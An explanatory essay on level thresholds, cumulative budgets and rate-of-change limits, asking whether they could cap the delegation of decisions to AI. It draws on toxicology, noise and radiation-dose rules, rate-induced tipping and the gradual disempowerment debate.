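# Cumulative budgets and rate-of-change limits, and whether they could cap delegation to AI

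## Limits on level, total and speed

A cumulative budget limits the running total of a quantity since a fixed starting date. A rate-of-change limit, or speed limit, restricts how much the quantity may change within a stated time. Both are alternatives to the more familiar level threshold, which limits the quantity's value at a given moment. Examples of level thresholds are the maximum load of a lift and the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. Radiation protection already uses running totals of dose, climate policy uses carbon budgets, and electricity grid operators limit ramp rates (how quickly a power plant changes its output).

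A limit on level has no effect until the quantity reaches it, which is the reason to consider an alternative. This hardly matters for a lift, but it is a problem when damage builds up along the way or when reversing a process gets harder the further it goes. The spread of AI into decision-making may well be such a process. Companies and public bodies hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time. Each handover can be sensible on its own terms, and there is no obvious moment to object. The question is whether a limit on the pace of handovers, or on their running total, could apply long before AI makes nearly all the decisions.

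### The three limits in symbols

Let x(t) be the value at time t of whatever quantity someone wants to limit. A level threshold L requires

x(t) ≤ L at every time t.

This rule doesn't limit how fast x reaches a level or how long it stays there. x can stay just below L for decades without breaking the rule.

A cumulative budget B requires that the total since the starting date t₀ stay within B:

∫ x(s) ds, taken from t₀ to t, ≤ B,

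or, where readings come monthly or yearly, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B. High values are permissible provided they are brief. What a budget rules out is persistence: a quantity that holds steady at some value c, however small, exhausts the budget after a time B/c. In many uses only the part of x above a baseline counts, the baseline being the starting value from which the count runs. A quantity that stays at its baseline then costs nothing.

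A rate-of-change limit R requires, for a window of length T,

x(t) − x(t − T) ≤ R at every time t.

The window is the rolling period that the measurement covers. With R at 5 percentage points and T at 12 months, no reading may be more than 5 points above the reading a year earlier. The rule allows any final level to be reached, given enough time. It also allows a jump of the full 5 points in one afternoon, as long as no further increase follows for a year. The rule limits only increases, but a matching limit can cover decreases where a sudden fall would also do damage.

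### One office under three limits

Take an office that decides applications for a public benefit. AI has made 20% of its decisions for some years, and now the share starts to rise by one percentage point a month, so that after t months it is x(t) = 20 + t. Suppose the office is subject to an 80% threshold, a cap of 5 points in any 12 months, and a budget of 200 point-months above the 20% baseline. (A point-month is one percentage point above the baseline, held for one month.)

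The threshold has no effect until month 60, when AI makes 80% of decisions. The growth breaks the speed limit in month 6, when the share is 26%, six points higher than a year before. The budget runs out in month 20, when the share is 40%. After t months the share is t points above the baseline, so the running total is t²/2, which reaches 200 when t = 20. Adding up monthly readings also gives month 20, since the total is 190 after 19 months and 210 after 20.

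Other paths give quite different results under the same three rules.

| Path of the AI share, from 20% | 80% threshold | 5 points in any 12 months | 200 point-months above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1 point a month | Reached in month 60 | Broken in month 6 | Runs out in month 20 |
| Rises 0.4 points a month | Reached in month 150 | Never broken | Runs out in month 32 |
| Jumps to 70% and stays there | Never reached | Broken at once | Runs out after 4 months |
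| Jumps to 90% for two months, then returns to 20% | Broken at once | Broken at once | Never runs out (140 used) |

The slow climb deserves a second look. At 0.4 points a month, or 4.8 a year, the office never breaks the speed limit, and AI makes every one of its decisions in under 17 years. The budget runs out on the way regardless, and only a year later than it did under the faster climb, although the growth is less than half as quick. (Under steady growth of r points a month a budget lasts √(2B/r) months, so slowing down stretches it by less than one might hope.)

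One point a month is about twice as fast as the nearest real figure. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites data from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% did in 2025. That is a rise of 11.5 points in two years, or nearly half a point a month, and a cap of 5 points in any 12 months would have allowed at most 10. The data count firms that use AI at all, which is very different from the share of decisions that AI makes.

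The order in which the office broke the three limits depends on the numbers chosen for them, so breaking the speed limit first doesn't show that it is the best of the three. A 25% threshold would also have stopped the growth in month 6, and a 40% threshold would have stopped it at about the time the budget ran out. The limits differ more in what they allow afterwards. A 25% threshold holds the office at 25% permanently, while the speed limit lets it go on to 30% the next year and 35% the year after, reaching 80% in twelve years instead of five.

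Once the budget is spent, the share has to drop from 40% to the 20% baseline overnight and stay there, because any further month above the baseline would exceed the budget. An office that wanted to lower its share as gradually as it had raised it would have had to start in month 14. Company budgets have a similar but milder effect, since they reset and a cumulative budget with a fixed starting date does not. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026), a paper on how a head office should ration investment, cites evidence from Décaire and Sosyura that managers who exhaust their budgets stop spending until the next reset, whatever opportunities come up in the meantime.

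### Thresholds on an integral and on a derivative

A budget and a speed limit are both level thresholds. The budget applies to the running total of x, which is its integral, and the speed limit applies to the change in x over the window. If that change is divided by T and the window is short, the speed limit becomes a threshold on the derivative.

Limits on the total or the speed still have the usual problems of thresholds. Somebody has to choose B or R and can choose badly. People who find the limit inconvenient can press for a higher one as it comes near, as they can with L. Growth of 4.9 points a year never breaks a cap of 5. Anyone who distrusts the 80% threshold because 80 was a guess should distrust the 5 and the 200 too.

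The quantity under the limit does behave differently. A total of amounts above a baseline can't fall unless the rule gives credit for time below the baseline, so a period of restraint stops it growing but doesn't reduce it. The change over a rolling window, by contrast, shrinks during a pause as earlier increases drop out of the window. After a year's pause the office has its full 5 points available again, no matter how far it has already gone. A speed limit is therefore easy to comply with, but it is a weak protection against a process that takes decades.

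### The stock of delegation and exposure to it

Delegation is letting an AI system make a decision that takes effect without prior review by a person able to change it. The extent of delegation is how much of the decision-making in a stated domain works this way at a given time, and the pace is how fast that extent grows. Some cases are hard to classify. The World Economic Forum article describes a recruiter who approves the final choice from a shortlist that AI drew up. The recruiter has not delegated the hiring decision, but has arguably delegated the decision to reject everyone left off the list.

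The extent of delegation is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, and a cap on it is a level threshold. The budget of 200 point-months limits exposure, which is the stock multiplied by the time it lasts. An office that has had AI at 40% for one month and an office that has had it at 40% for ten years have the same extent of delegation on the day of an inspection, but their exposures are 20 and 2,400 point-months. An inspector needs to know only the stock if the only danger is that AI makes bad decisions today, but the duration also matters if the danger is that staff who have not decided a case in ten years can no longer do it.

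The extent of delegation is easy to confuse with exposure because it is also a running total of a kind, the sum of all past handovers less the decisions that people have taken back. A rule that the office may hand over at most 60 further points, net, is the same as the 80% threshold, even if someone calls it a budget. The units distinguish the three quantities, since extent is measured in percent, pace in points per year, and exposure in point-months.

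*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model of one person and an AI adviser to show why the distinction matters in practice. It treats the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice as a stock that grows with use and fades with disuse. Oberman's example is a driver who asks for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not work out the route alone. A check at the start of the relationship cannot bound the eventual loss, because the advice later changes the quantity that the check measured. A standing cap on the fraction does bound how much control the person can lose from any given point on, but neither a cap nor resetting the relationship recovers what the advice has already steered away. The model also leaves out the decay of unaided skill, and Oberman notes that neither safeguard would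 bound that loss. The model covers one person at a time, and Oberman says explicitly that the guarantee does not extend to a whole society, where the people who maintain the cap also use the advice.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The main reason to ask about slow change across a whole society is the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not function without human participation. AI removes that dependence by offering a more competitive substitute in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. Managers and officials come under pressure to use the substitute, and those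 who refuse lose out to competitors who accept it. Once people are no longer needed, their votes and consumer choices have less influence, and they lose the unspoken leverage of being indispensable. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose wages it no longer taxes.

The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be effectively irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The process can also begin before delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study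 of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, whose output may already drift from what people working alone would have valued.

If this is right, a threshold meant to catch a dramatic event is of little use, since no single step is dramatic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that in armed forces, small decreases in human control might go undetected until commanders have already ceded their authority, and suggests tracking control over time.

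The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects to the argument because people will still own the capital when they no longer earn wages, and its income will flow to them. Its author considers extreme concentration of power among a few humans about ten times more likely than a world in which AI does what its makers intend and all humans lose power anyway. The essay also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good thing. If so, a cap on delegation has a real drawback, because it blocks good handovers along with bad ones. The essay adds that the work can wait, because slow change leaves time to understand the problem and respond. This seems too quick, since time helps only if something prompts people to use it, as a limit that trips early would. A reply from the other side, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, lists leaving the problem to future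 AI among the common ways of avoiding it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the sociological objection that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies mobilise and quarrel, so the path may branch, reverse or jump. This is a fair criticism of any smooth curve, including the example of the office that moves one point a month. If public resistance would halt the process anyway, the case for a limit is weaker, though resistance might also produce a limit. A sudden jump would exceed a speed limit at once but might not reach an 80% threshold.

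Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence as stopgaps and consider the location of any tipping point an open research question, so nobody can say what L should be for a whole society. People can set a speed limit without knowing where a tipping point lies, but if one exists, a speed limit alone only delays reaching it.

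## Choosing the kind of limit from how the harm arises

A rate-of-change limit can prevent harm or only postpone it, depending on how the harm arises. Before choosing any numbers, a designer has to ask whether the damage depends on the level of a quantity, its total over time, or how fast it changes. Imagining the quantity held constant helps to distinguish these cases. An overloaded lift is dangerous at once, and waiting adds little. A constant small dose of lead does more damage every month. Some systems would be safe at any constant value and fail only because the value changed too fast.

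Toxicologists have argued for more than a century about how concentration and time combine, so poisons are a good place to start.

### Haber's rule and recovery

The German chemist Fritz Haber needed a simple way to compare the war gases of the First World War. He multiplied the concentration C of a gas, in milligrams per cubic metre of air, by the time T in minutes that an animal had to breathe it before it died. Haber's rule is that this product is constant for a given gas:

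C × T = constant.

Under Haber's law, the harm from a poisonous gas depends on its concentration multiplied by the exposure time, so ten minutes at a concentration of 50 should do the same harm as 50 minutes at 10. The smaller the product needed to cause a given harm, the more poisonous the gas. *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* (Witschi, 1999) gives Haber's figures as 450 for phosgene and 7,500 for chlorine. Where the rule holds, a limit on the running total is exactly right, because nothing else about the exposure affects the harm.

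Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury published experiments on cats in which the rule worked fairly well for phosgene but failed for hydrocyanic acid. In the phosgene results that Witschi reprints, every cat with a product of 750 or more died, whether it had breathed 10 milligrams for two hours or 500 for three minutes. Every cat with a product below 500 survived, and of the three at exactly 500, one died. With hydrocyanic acid, two minutes at 500 milligrams, a product of 1,000, killed one cat, but another survived three hours at 125 milligrams, a product of 22,500.

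Flury's explanation was that the body detoxifies cyanide as it comes in, so that a slow supply does less harm. He proposed subtracting a constant e for what the body can clear:

(C − e) × T = constant.

This is a budget above a baseline, like the one for the benefits office. Flury considered it only a rough description, since it implies that every concentration below e is perfectly safe. It also doesn't fit all of Flury's data. One cat died after two hours at 40 milligrams, and no single value of e can account for both that cat and the survivor at 125.

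Some poisons allow no recovery at all. The pharmacologist Hermann Druckrey fed rats a dye called butter yellow, which causes liver cancer, at daily doses that differed tenfold. Tumours took 350 days to appear at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and 34 days at 150, but the total that each rat had eaten by then was about 1,000 milligrams in both cases. Druckrey concluded that each dose did irreversible damage and that the damage simply added up. (Radiation protection rests on a similar assumption about cancer, the linear no-threshold model.)

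Rozman and Doull (2001), in *The Role of Time as a Quantifiable Variable of Toxicity*, argue that apparent exceptions to Haber's rule occur when recovery goes on during the experiment. Their best evidence comes from two closely related dioxins. In rats, a single dose followed the rule for the dioxin with a half-life of 200 days or more, but not for the one with a half-life of about 20 days. When the experimenters topped up the second dioxin every four days to keep the amount in the body roughly constant, it followed the rule too.

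Damage can persist after a substance has left the body, so both durations matter. Diethylnitrosamine has a half-life of ten minutes in rats, yet its power to cause cancer follows the total dose reasonably well, because the damage to DNA lasts for weeks or months. Rozman and Doull advise looking at whichever is slower, the removal of the poison or the repair of the injury.

A small equation shows why recovery decides between a budget and a threshold. Let D be the accumulated damage, x the exposure and τ the time that recovery takes:

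dD/dt = x − D/τ.

If x is constant and D starts at zero, the solution is D = xτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. While t is much shorter than τ, D is close to x × t, which is Haber's rule. Once t is much longer than τ, D settles at xτ and depends only on the level. With a recovery time of one week, the damage is 93% of the running total after a day and only 10% after ten weeks. A budget can therefore be the right limit for an exposure over a day, and a level threshold for the same exposure over a year.

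The equation still treats a doubling of the exposure as twice as harmful, which is often wrong. *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* (ten Berge et al., 1986) re-analysed older animal experiments and found that Cⁿ × T often predicts deaths better than C × T, with an exponent n that differs between chemicals. If n is 2, doubling the concentration does as much harm as quadrupling the duration. The limit should still apply to a total, but it has to be a total of Cⁿ, so that high concentrations count for more.

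### An average, a short-term limit and a ceiling

Many chemicals do harm in more than one way, and workplace limits for them come in sets. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a guide from an American association of workplace health specialists, describes the usual set for airborne chemicals. A limit on average exposure over the eight-hour working day protects against chronic effects. A 15-minute limit protects against irritation, lasting tissue damage and the kind of drowsiness that causes accidents. Exposure may rise above the eight-hour limit, up to the 15-minute limit, at most four times a day, for less than 15 minutes each time and with at least an hour in between. For substances that act too fast for an average to protect workers, ACGIH sets a ceiling that exposure should never exceed.

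The eight-hour average is a budget with a window of one shift. US law, in OSHA's *Table Z-2*, sets it at 200 parts per million (ppm) for the solvent toluene, or 1,600 ppm-hours a day. On its own, this would allow an hour at 1,600 ppm, eight times the limit, followed by seven hours of clean air. ACGIH gives this pattern as an example of what the arithmetic must not be used to justify. The law prevents it with a ceiling of 300 ppm, which a worker's exposure may exceed for no more than ten minutes in the shift, and never by going above 500 ppm. Ten minutes at 500 ppm uses only 83 of the 1,600 ppm-hours, so the peak limits rule out short, high exposures that the average alone would allow.

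The count also starts again from zero each morning, which makes sense only if the body recovers overnight. ACGIH describes a method by Brief and Scala that lowers the limit for long shifts in proportion to both the longer exposure and the shorter recovery. A 12-hour shift has one and a half times the usual exposure and three quarters of the usual rest (12 hours instead of 16), so the permitted concentration falls by half.

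### Two theories of noise

Noise limits are budgets as well, and in the United States the research agency and the regulator calculate them differently because they started from different theories of harm. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), from the federal institute for research on workplace safety, gives the permitted hours at a sound level of L decibels as

T = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3).

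This limit allows eight hours at 85 dB, four at 88 dB or sixteen at 82 dB. The day's dose is the sum of the hours spent at each level divided by the hours permitted at that level. Two hours at 88 dB and six at 82 dB come to 2/4 + 6/16, or 87.5% of the day's allowance.

The formula uses 3 because decibels are logarithmic, and an increase of 3 dB doubles the sound energy. Halving the exposure time for each 3 dB increase therefore keeps the total energy the same. This is Haber's rule applied to sound energy instead of poison.

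eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure* sets out the legal rule, which starts from 90 dB and halves the allowed time for every 5 dB increase. By the table that employers must use to decide who needs hearing tests, the same working day uses only about 44% of the allowed dose. The gap comes entirely from the higher starting level. Below 90 dB, a 5 dB step counts the noise more heavily than a 3 dB step would, and with a 3 dB step from 90 dB the day would use 28%.

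The difference in theory shows up at high levels. At 100 dB the law permits two hours of exposure and NIOSH permits 15 minutes. A factor of about two and a half in that eightfold gap comes from the law's 5 dB step, which halves the permitted time for every 5 dB increase. An increase of 5 dB more than triples the sound energy received per minute. Halving the time is therefore justified only if short, loud exposures do less harm per unit of energy, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6 in ten Berge's formula.

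*The Relationship of the Exchange Rate to Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* (Suter, 1992) traces the 5 dB step to criteria from the 1960s that gave credit for quiet intervals because temporary hearing loss can fade during them. Successive committees simplified these criteria, and the federal standard of 1969 kept the 5 dB step but dropped the conditions about intervals. Suter points out that the rule assumes breaks in the noise without guaranteeing them. For example, two unbroken hours at 100 dB comply with it.

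The field evidence mostly favours the energy theory. Suter reports an analysis of 20 groups of workers exposed to noise that varied or came in bursts. Up to a daily average of about 100 dB, their hearing loss was close to what steady noise of equal energy would have caused. Forestry workers and some miners lost less hearing than predicted, and breaks help laboratory animals, but pauses in a factory are rarely quiet enough to have that effect. NIOSH recommended the 5 dB step in 1972 but later dropped it. It estimates the excess risk of hearing impairment after 40 years at 8% for a daily average of 85 dB and 25% for 90 dB. The legal text still used 90 dB and the 5 dB step in June 2026.

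NIOSH also decided that continuous noise needs no separate ceiling, because the budget already limits exposure at 115 dB to 28 seconds. The same arithmetic would allow exposure to toluene at a thousand times the permitted average concentration for 28 seconds, so a budget clearly isn't enough for toluene. For sudden bangs, NIOSH keeps a ceiling of 140 dB, a number that one hearing researcher described as little more than a guess when it was first proposed.

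### When speed does the damage

Neither a level threshold nor a budget addresses harm that comes from how fast something changes. A person following a guide through fog, for example, can go anywhere, for any distance, without getting lost, as long as the guide walks slowly enough to stay in sight.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give a mathematical account of this kind of failure, which they call rate-induced tipping. A system can tip because conditions cross a critical level, or because a random shock knocks it out of place. In rate-induced tipping, the state in which the system would rest keeps moving, and the system fails to keep up. Their simplest nonlinear example has a state x, an outside condition λ and a positive constant μ:

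dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Suppose first that λ is fixed. The system is at rest when (x + λ)² = μ, so there are two resting states, x = −λ − √μ and x = −λ + √μ. The lower one is stable, so the system returns to it after a small push. The upper one is unstable, and x grows without limit if it rises above that state. The gap between them is always 2√μ, so the system is equally safe at every fixed λ.

Now let λ rise at a steady rate r, and follow the sum y = x + λ instead of x. Since dy/dt = dx/dt + dλ/dt,

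dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

A resting state requires y² = μ − r. If r is below μ, there is a stable resting state at y = −√(μ − r), where x follows its moving target at a constant distance. If r is above μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so no resting state exists and y grows without bound from any starting point. The critical rate is therefore μ.

With μ = 1 and r = 0.75, a system that starts at rest does not collapse, however far λ moves. With r = 1.25, it has collapsed by the time λ has moved 6.7 units, even though it would have been stable at every value up to and including 6.7 if λ had moved slowly. A threshold on the level of λ is therefore not a useful warning, because no value of λ is dangerous in itself. Confining λ to a range narrower than 2√μ would prevent the collapse, but it would also rule out nearly all the slow movement that does no harm. A better warning sign is the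 lag, meaning how far x has fallen behind its resting state.

The safe speed also depends on where the system starts. If it starts displaced towards the unstable state, with y at a positive value y₀ below √μ, the critical rate falls to μ − y₀². With μ = 1 and y₀ = 0.6, the critical rate is 0.64 instead of 1, so a rate of 0.75 would now be too fast.

Ashwin and colleagues also analyze a linear version that is easier to use as a rule of thumb. If a system recovers in a time τ and tips once it lags by more than a distance R, then any speed below R/τ is safe, even if the speed varies. The safe speed is therefore lower when recovery is slow, the same condition that made the running total important for poisons.

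This result applies to the speed at each moment. A cap on the change within a window is weaker because it allows all of that change to happen in one jump. In the example with μ = 1, a sudden jump in λ of more than 2 units tips the system, even if a long pause follows. The window has to be short compared with the recovery time, or the change allowed within it has to be small enough to be safe in a single step.

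It is less clear how often this happens outside models. Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate it in a simplified model of the global climate. Studies cited in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (2026) extend the idea to tropical cyclones, smouldering fires, ice sheets and, in work by Ritchie and colleagues (2023), human systems. It is hard to identify the mechanism from data. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) reports that one group found signs of a critical level in ancient climate records, while another used such records to argue that random shocks caused the abrupt warmings of the last ice age.

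### A decision procedure

1. Imagine the quantity held constant at various values. If harm appears at once and doesn't grow, use a level threshold. If it grows with time, limit the total. If every constant value is harmless and only movement hurts, limit the speed.

2. Where the total matters, find out how long recovery takes. If there is no recovery, the count should never reset. If people recover overnight, a daily window will do. If recovery takes minutes, the total over a day says little and a level threshold is better.

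3. Work out the worst pattern that the chosen limit still permits, such as a short, extreme peak under a budget, and ask whether it does harm. If the worst pattern is harmful, add a second limit that rules it out. If it isn't, leave the second limit out, as NIOSH did for continuous noise.

This procedure fails at its first step when nobody knows how the harm arises. For substances whose short-term effects are undocumented, ACGIH by default lets exposure exceed three times the daily average for no more than 15 minutes at a time, at most four times a day, and never lets it exceed five times the average. It chose the factor of three on statistical grounds. In a well-controlled process, only about 5% of readings exceed roughly three times the typical value, so more frequent peaks suggest that the process is out of control, whatever the substance does to people. Someone who doesn't know what level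 is dangerous can still measure the normal range and set a limit a little above it.

Which rule is more cautious can also depend on the direction of extrapolation. The National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) includes an example that uses Haber's rule to convert a limit of 12 ppm for 15 minutes into 3 ppm for an hour. *Concentration-Time Relationships*, a dissertation from Emory University, suggests an exponent of 3.5 as a protective default for severe hazards, a value that 95% of the chemicals studied do not exceed. With that exponent, the one-hour limit would be 8 ppm, which is less strict. But if the known limit is 3 ppm for an hour, Haber's rule gives a 15-minute limit of 12 ppm, while the higher exponent gives only 4.5 ppm. When the mechanism is unknown, the cautious approach is to calculate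 the limit under each plausible theory and use the strictest result.

How harm arises from delegation to AI is still in dispute. Such a dispute usually calls for a provisional limit of each kind, on level, total and speed, and a dated record of every reading. Anyone can later use the record to work out all three and drop the limits that turn out to be unnecessary. A single total or an annual average would not allow this.

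## Radiation dose: a lifetime total for each person

People who work with radiation have something close to a personal lifetime budget. Their employers add up the dose each worker receives, and the rules are meant to keep the total over a working life below a level that corresponds to a chosen risk of cancer. Doses are usually measured in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert (Sv). The sievert is a measure of the energy the body absorbs, weighted by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. American rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

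### From a risk to a number

The linear no-threshold model holds that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero:

added risk = k × D,

where D is the total dose and k is the risk per sievert. As with Haber's rule for poisons, only the total counts, so 10 mSv this year and 10 mSv next year do the same harm as 20 mSv at once. The model also leaves no safe level at which to put a limit. Somebody has to decide how much added risk is acceptable and divide it by k.

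The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, and its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), judged that a worker's lifetime dose should stay around 1 Sv. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) puts k at about 5% per sievert, so the accepted risk is about 5%. (About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers in any case.) Over a 50-year career, 1 Sv averages 20 mSv a year. The ICRP applies that average over five-year periods, so a worker may receive up to 100 mSv in each period, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

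The United States still allows 50 mSv every year, with no five-year average, which adds up to 2.5 Sv over 50 years. When the NCRP advised NASA in 1989, experts equated that total with a 5% risk of fatal cancer, which implies a k of only 2% per sievert. At today's 5% per sievert, the same total carries a 12.5% risk. The ICRP lowered its limit around 1990, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to follow in 1991, and in 2012 it rejected its own staff's proposal to prepare a reduction. The law therefore permits a 12.5% risk, though very few American workers come near the limit.

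| Limit | Short-term maximum | Most over 50 years from age 18 | Added risk at 5% per Sv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP | 50 mSv in a year | 1,000 mSv | 5% |
| US legal limit | 50 mSv in a year | 2,500 mSv | 12.5% |
| NCRP guidance | 50 mSv in a year | 680 mSv | 3.4% |
| NASA | 250 mSv from a solar storm | 600 mSv | 3% |

### Age, sex and the astronauts

The NCRP recommends that a worker's lifetime dose not exceed 10 mSv multiplied by the worker's age. Someone who starts at 18 has an allowance of 180 mSv, which grows by 10 mSv every birthday. At 50 mSv a year, they would use it up during the fifth year and could then receive only 10 mSv a year. Someone who starts at 40 could receive 50 mSv a year for ten years. The larger allowance for people who start later has some basis in biology, since the risk from a given dose falls with age.

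NASA has changed its career limit several times. In 1970 a committee proposed 4 Sv, roughly the dose it expected to double an astronaut's risk of cancer between the ages of 35 and 55. *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions* describes a later recommendation that ranged from 1 Sv for a 24-year-old woman to 4 Sv for a 55-year-old man. From 1995 NASA limited the risk instead of the dose, to a 3% chance of dying from cancer caused by radiation. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) gives a single limit of 600 mSv for all ages and both sexes, calculated for a 35-year-old woman.

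The 3% came from a comparison with jobs such as farming and construction, where the lifetime risk of a fatal accident was between 2% and 5%. Those jobs later became much safer, and by 2000 the NCRP considered the comparison no longer viable. NASA kept the 3% but changed how it treats uncertainty. The earlier rule required even a pessimistic estimate of the risk, the 97.5th percentile, to stay below 3%, while the present rule uses the average estimate. According to the National Academies, the earlier method allowed a woman of 35 only 120 mSv. Her limit is now five times as high, although the official acceptable risk is still 3%.

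The budget is also too small for some of the missions space agencies are considering. NASA allows designers of long missions to admit up to 1.3 mSv a day in free space, which would use up the 600 mSv budget in about 15 months. The agencies recognise that a trip to Mars would take most astronauts over their career limits. As far as the National Academies knew in 2021, only NASA had a procedure for waiving the limit.

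### Badges, records and the duty to go lower

Workers carry a dosimeter, a badge or small electronic device that records the radiation reaching it. A badge can't measure the dose from inhaled radioactive dust, so employers estimate that separately. The record has to follow the worker from job to job, because a new employer who doesn't know about earlier doses will start the count at zero. Some countries, including Canada, keep a national register for this purpose.

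American dose records have gaps because employers must monitor a worker only if they expect the year's dose to exceed 5 mSv, which is 10% of the annual limit. Somebody who received just under 5 mSv every year for 50 years could accumulate almost 250 mSv without anyone having to measure it. The NRC says a lifetime total is not practical to measure, and calls its annual limits "essentially fractionated lifetime totals". One American procedure, available since 1991, does require a full lifetime history. It allows planned doses above the annual limit, totalling up to five times that limit over a lifetime, but no employer has ever used it. The NRC thinks the paperwork is part of the reason.

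The methods for calculating dose also change over the decades that a record covers. The ICRP has revised the weights it gives to different organs and types of radiation, so a millisievert recorded in 1985 is not quite the same quantity as one recorded in 2025. The ICRP advises adding the old and new figures together without correcting the old ones.

Even when doses are below the limits, most countries require employers to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA. Under the linear model every avoided dose prevents some expected harm, so employers must decide how much to spend on avoiding it. The NRC's reference price is $5,200 for each person-rem (one rem to one person), in 2014 dollars. A shield that would spare 20 workers 2 mSv each would avoid 4 person-rem, worth $20,800, so by this standard it is not worth buying for $50,000. Many nuclear operators have been willing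 to spend far more than the reference price.

### Fukushima

After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's government raised the dose limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 mSv. Under the linear model, the extra 150 mSv raises a worker's risk of cancer by about 0.75 percentage points. Raising the limit was probably right, since abandoning the reactors could have exposed many more people. But 100 mSv was already the emergency limit, and the government replaced it within days of the first real emergency. If obeying a budget in a crisis could do more harm than exceeding it, the budget needs an exception written in advance, with its own ceiling and end date.

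The other failure came during the clean-up. In July 2012 Japanese newspapers reported that an executive of a subcontractor had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead when they entered areas of high radiation, which made the recorded dose lower than the dose they received. A worker who reaches the limit has to leave the site, and the firm loses a trained employee, so both may prefer a low reading, although only the worker bears the health risk. Comparing the readings with fixed monitors in the same area could expose the trick, but comparing them with colleagues' dosimeters might not if all the workers had covered theirs.

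### Splitting the dose among more people

An employer can also stay within the rules by hiring more people. If a repair involves 400 mSv of exposure in total, two workers would receive 200 mSv each and exceed every annual limit in the table, but 20 temporary workers would receive 20 mSv each and exceed none. In both cases, the collective dose (the sum over all workers) is 400 person-mSv and the expected number of cancers is 0.02. The NRC reports that American employers sometimes bring in additional workers to spread the dose, and that this can make the job slower and more expensive.

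Splitting the dose is fairer, since 20 people each take on an added risk of 0.1% instead of two people taking on 1% each, but it doesn't protect the group. It would reduce the total harm only if the linear model were wrong and small doses did less damage per millisievert than large ones. In the present system, ALARA discourages splitting because it applies a price per person-rem to the collective dose. Avoiding the whole 400 person-mSv is worth $208,000 however many workers share it.

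A budget on delegation to AI would have the same weakness if it applied to each office separately. An office that keeps its AI share 60 points above the baseline for ten months uses 600 point-months, three times the budget of 200 in the earlier example. If ten offices of equal size split that increase evenly, each uses 60 point-months and complies. Spreading the increase might be acceptable if the harm is that one office's staff lose their skills, since people in all ten would still decide most cases. But it would not reduce a harm that depends on how many decisions AI makes across the country.

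### The dispute over small doses

The evidence for the linear model comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. There is also a biological argument for the model, since a threshold would exist only if cells repaired all the damage from small doses or if a single track of radiation could do no harm, which NRC staff judged unlikely in 2012. But cells do repair DNA and adapt to stress, which could make small doses less harmful than the model implies. Some critics even say that small doses are good for people, but the NRC found no compelling evidence for this and rejected petitions based on it in 2021.

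Studies of people exposed to small doses can't easily settle the matter, because ordinary cancer hides the effect. If 20% of a group of N people die of cancer anyway, chance alone varies the number of deaths with a standard deviation of 0.4√N. The linear model predicts 0.05 × D × N additional deaths from a dose of D sieverts each. For these to reach two standard deviations,

N = 256/D².

A study would need about 26,000 people to detect harm at 100 mSv and about 2.6 million at 10 mSv, even if their normal death rate were known exactly. Small differences in smoking would outweigh any effect of the lower dose, so failing to find harm at 10 mSv is weak evidence that there is none.

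A threshold would have the same effect as the constant that Flury subtracted for cyanide. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer could be no higher than 10 mSv. If a threshold of 10 mSv applied once to the lifetime total, it would exempt 10 mSv out of 1,000 and hardly matter. If cells cleared the damage every year and the threshold applied again each year, it would exempt half of the ICRP's 20 mSv a year. So how long recovery takes matters at least as much as whether there is a threshold.

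### The American rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump sided with the critics in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It states that the linear model lacks a "sound scientific basis", and it told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, consider fixed limits instead, and issue final rules by 23 November 2026. The order's better argument is that other sources of energy harm people too, for instance through air pollution, so a country that avoids tiny radiation risks by building fewer nuclear plants may end up less safe. That would justify a less cautious rule even if the linear model were exactly right.

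The Energy Department moved first. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that it dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement.

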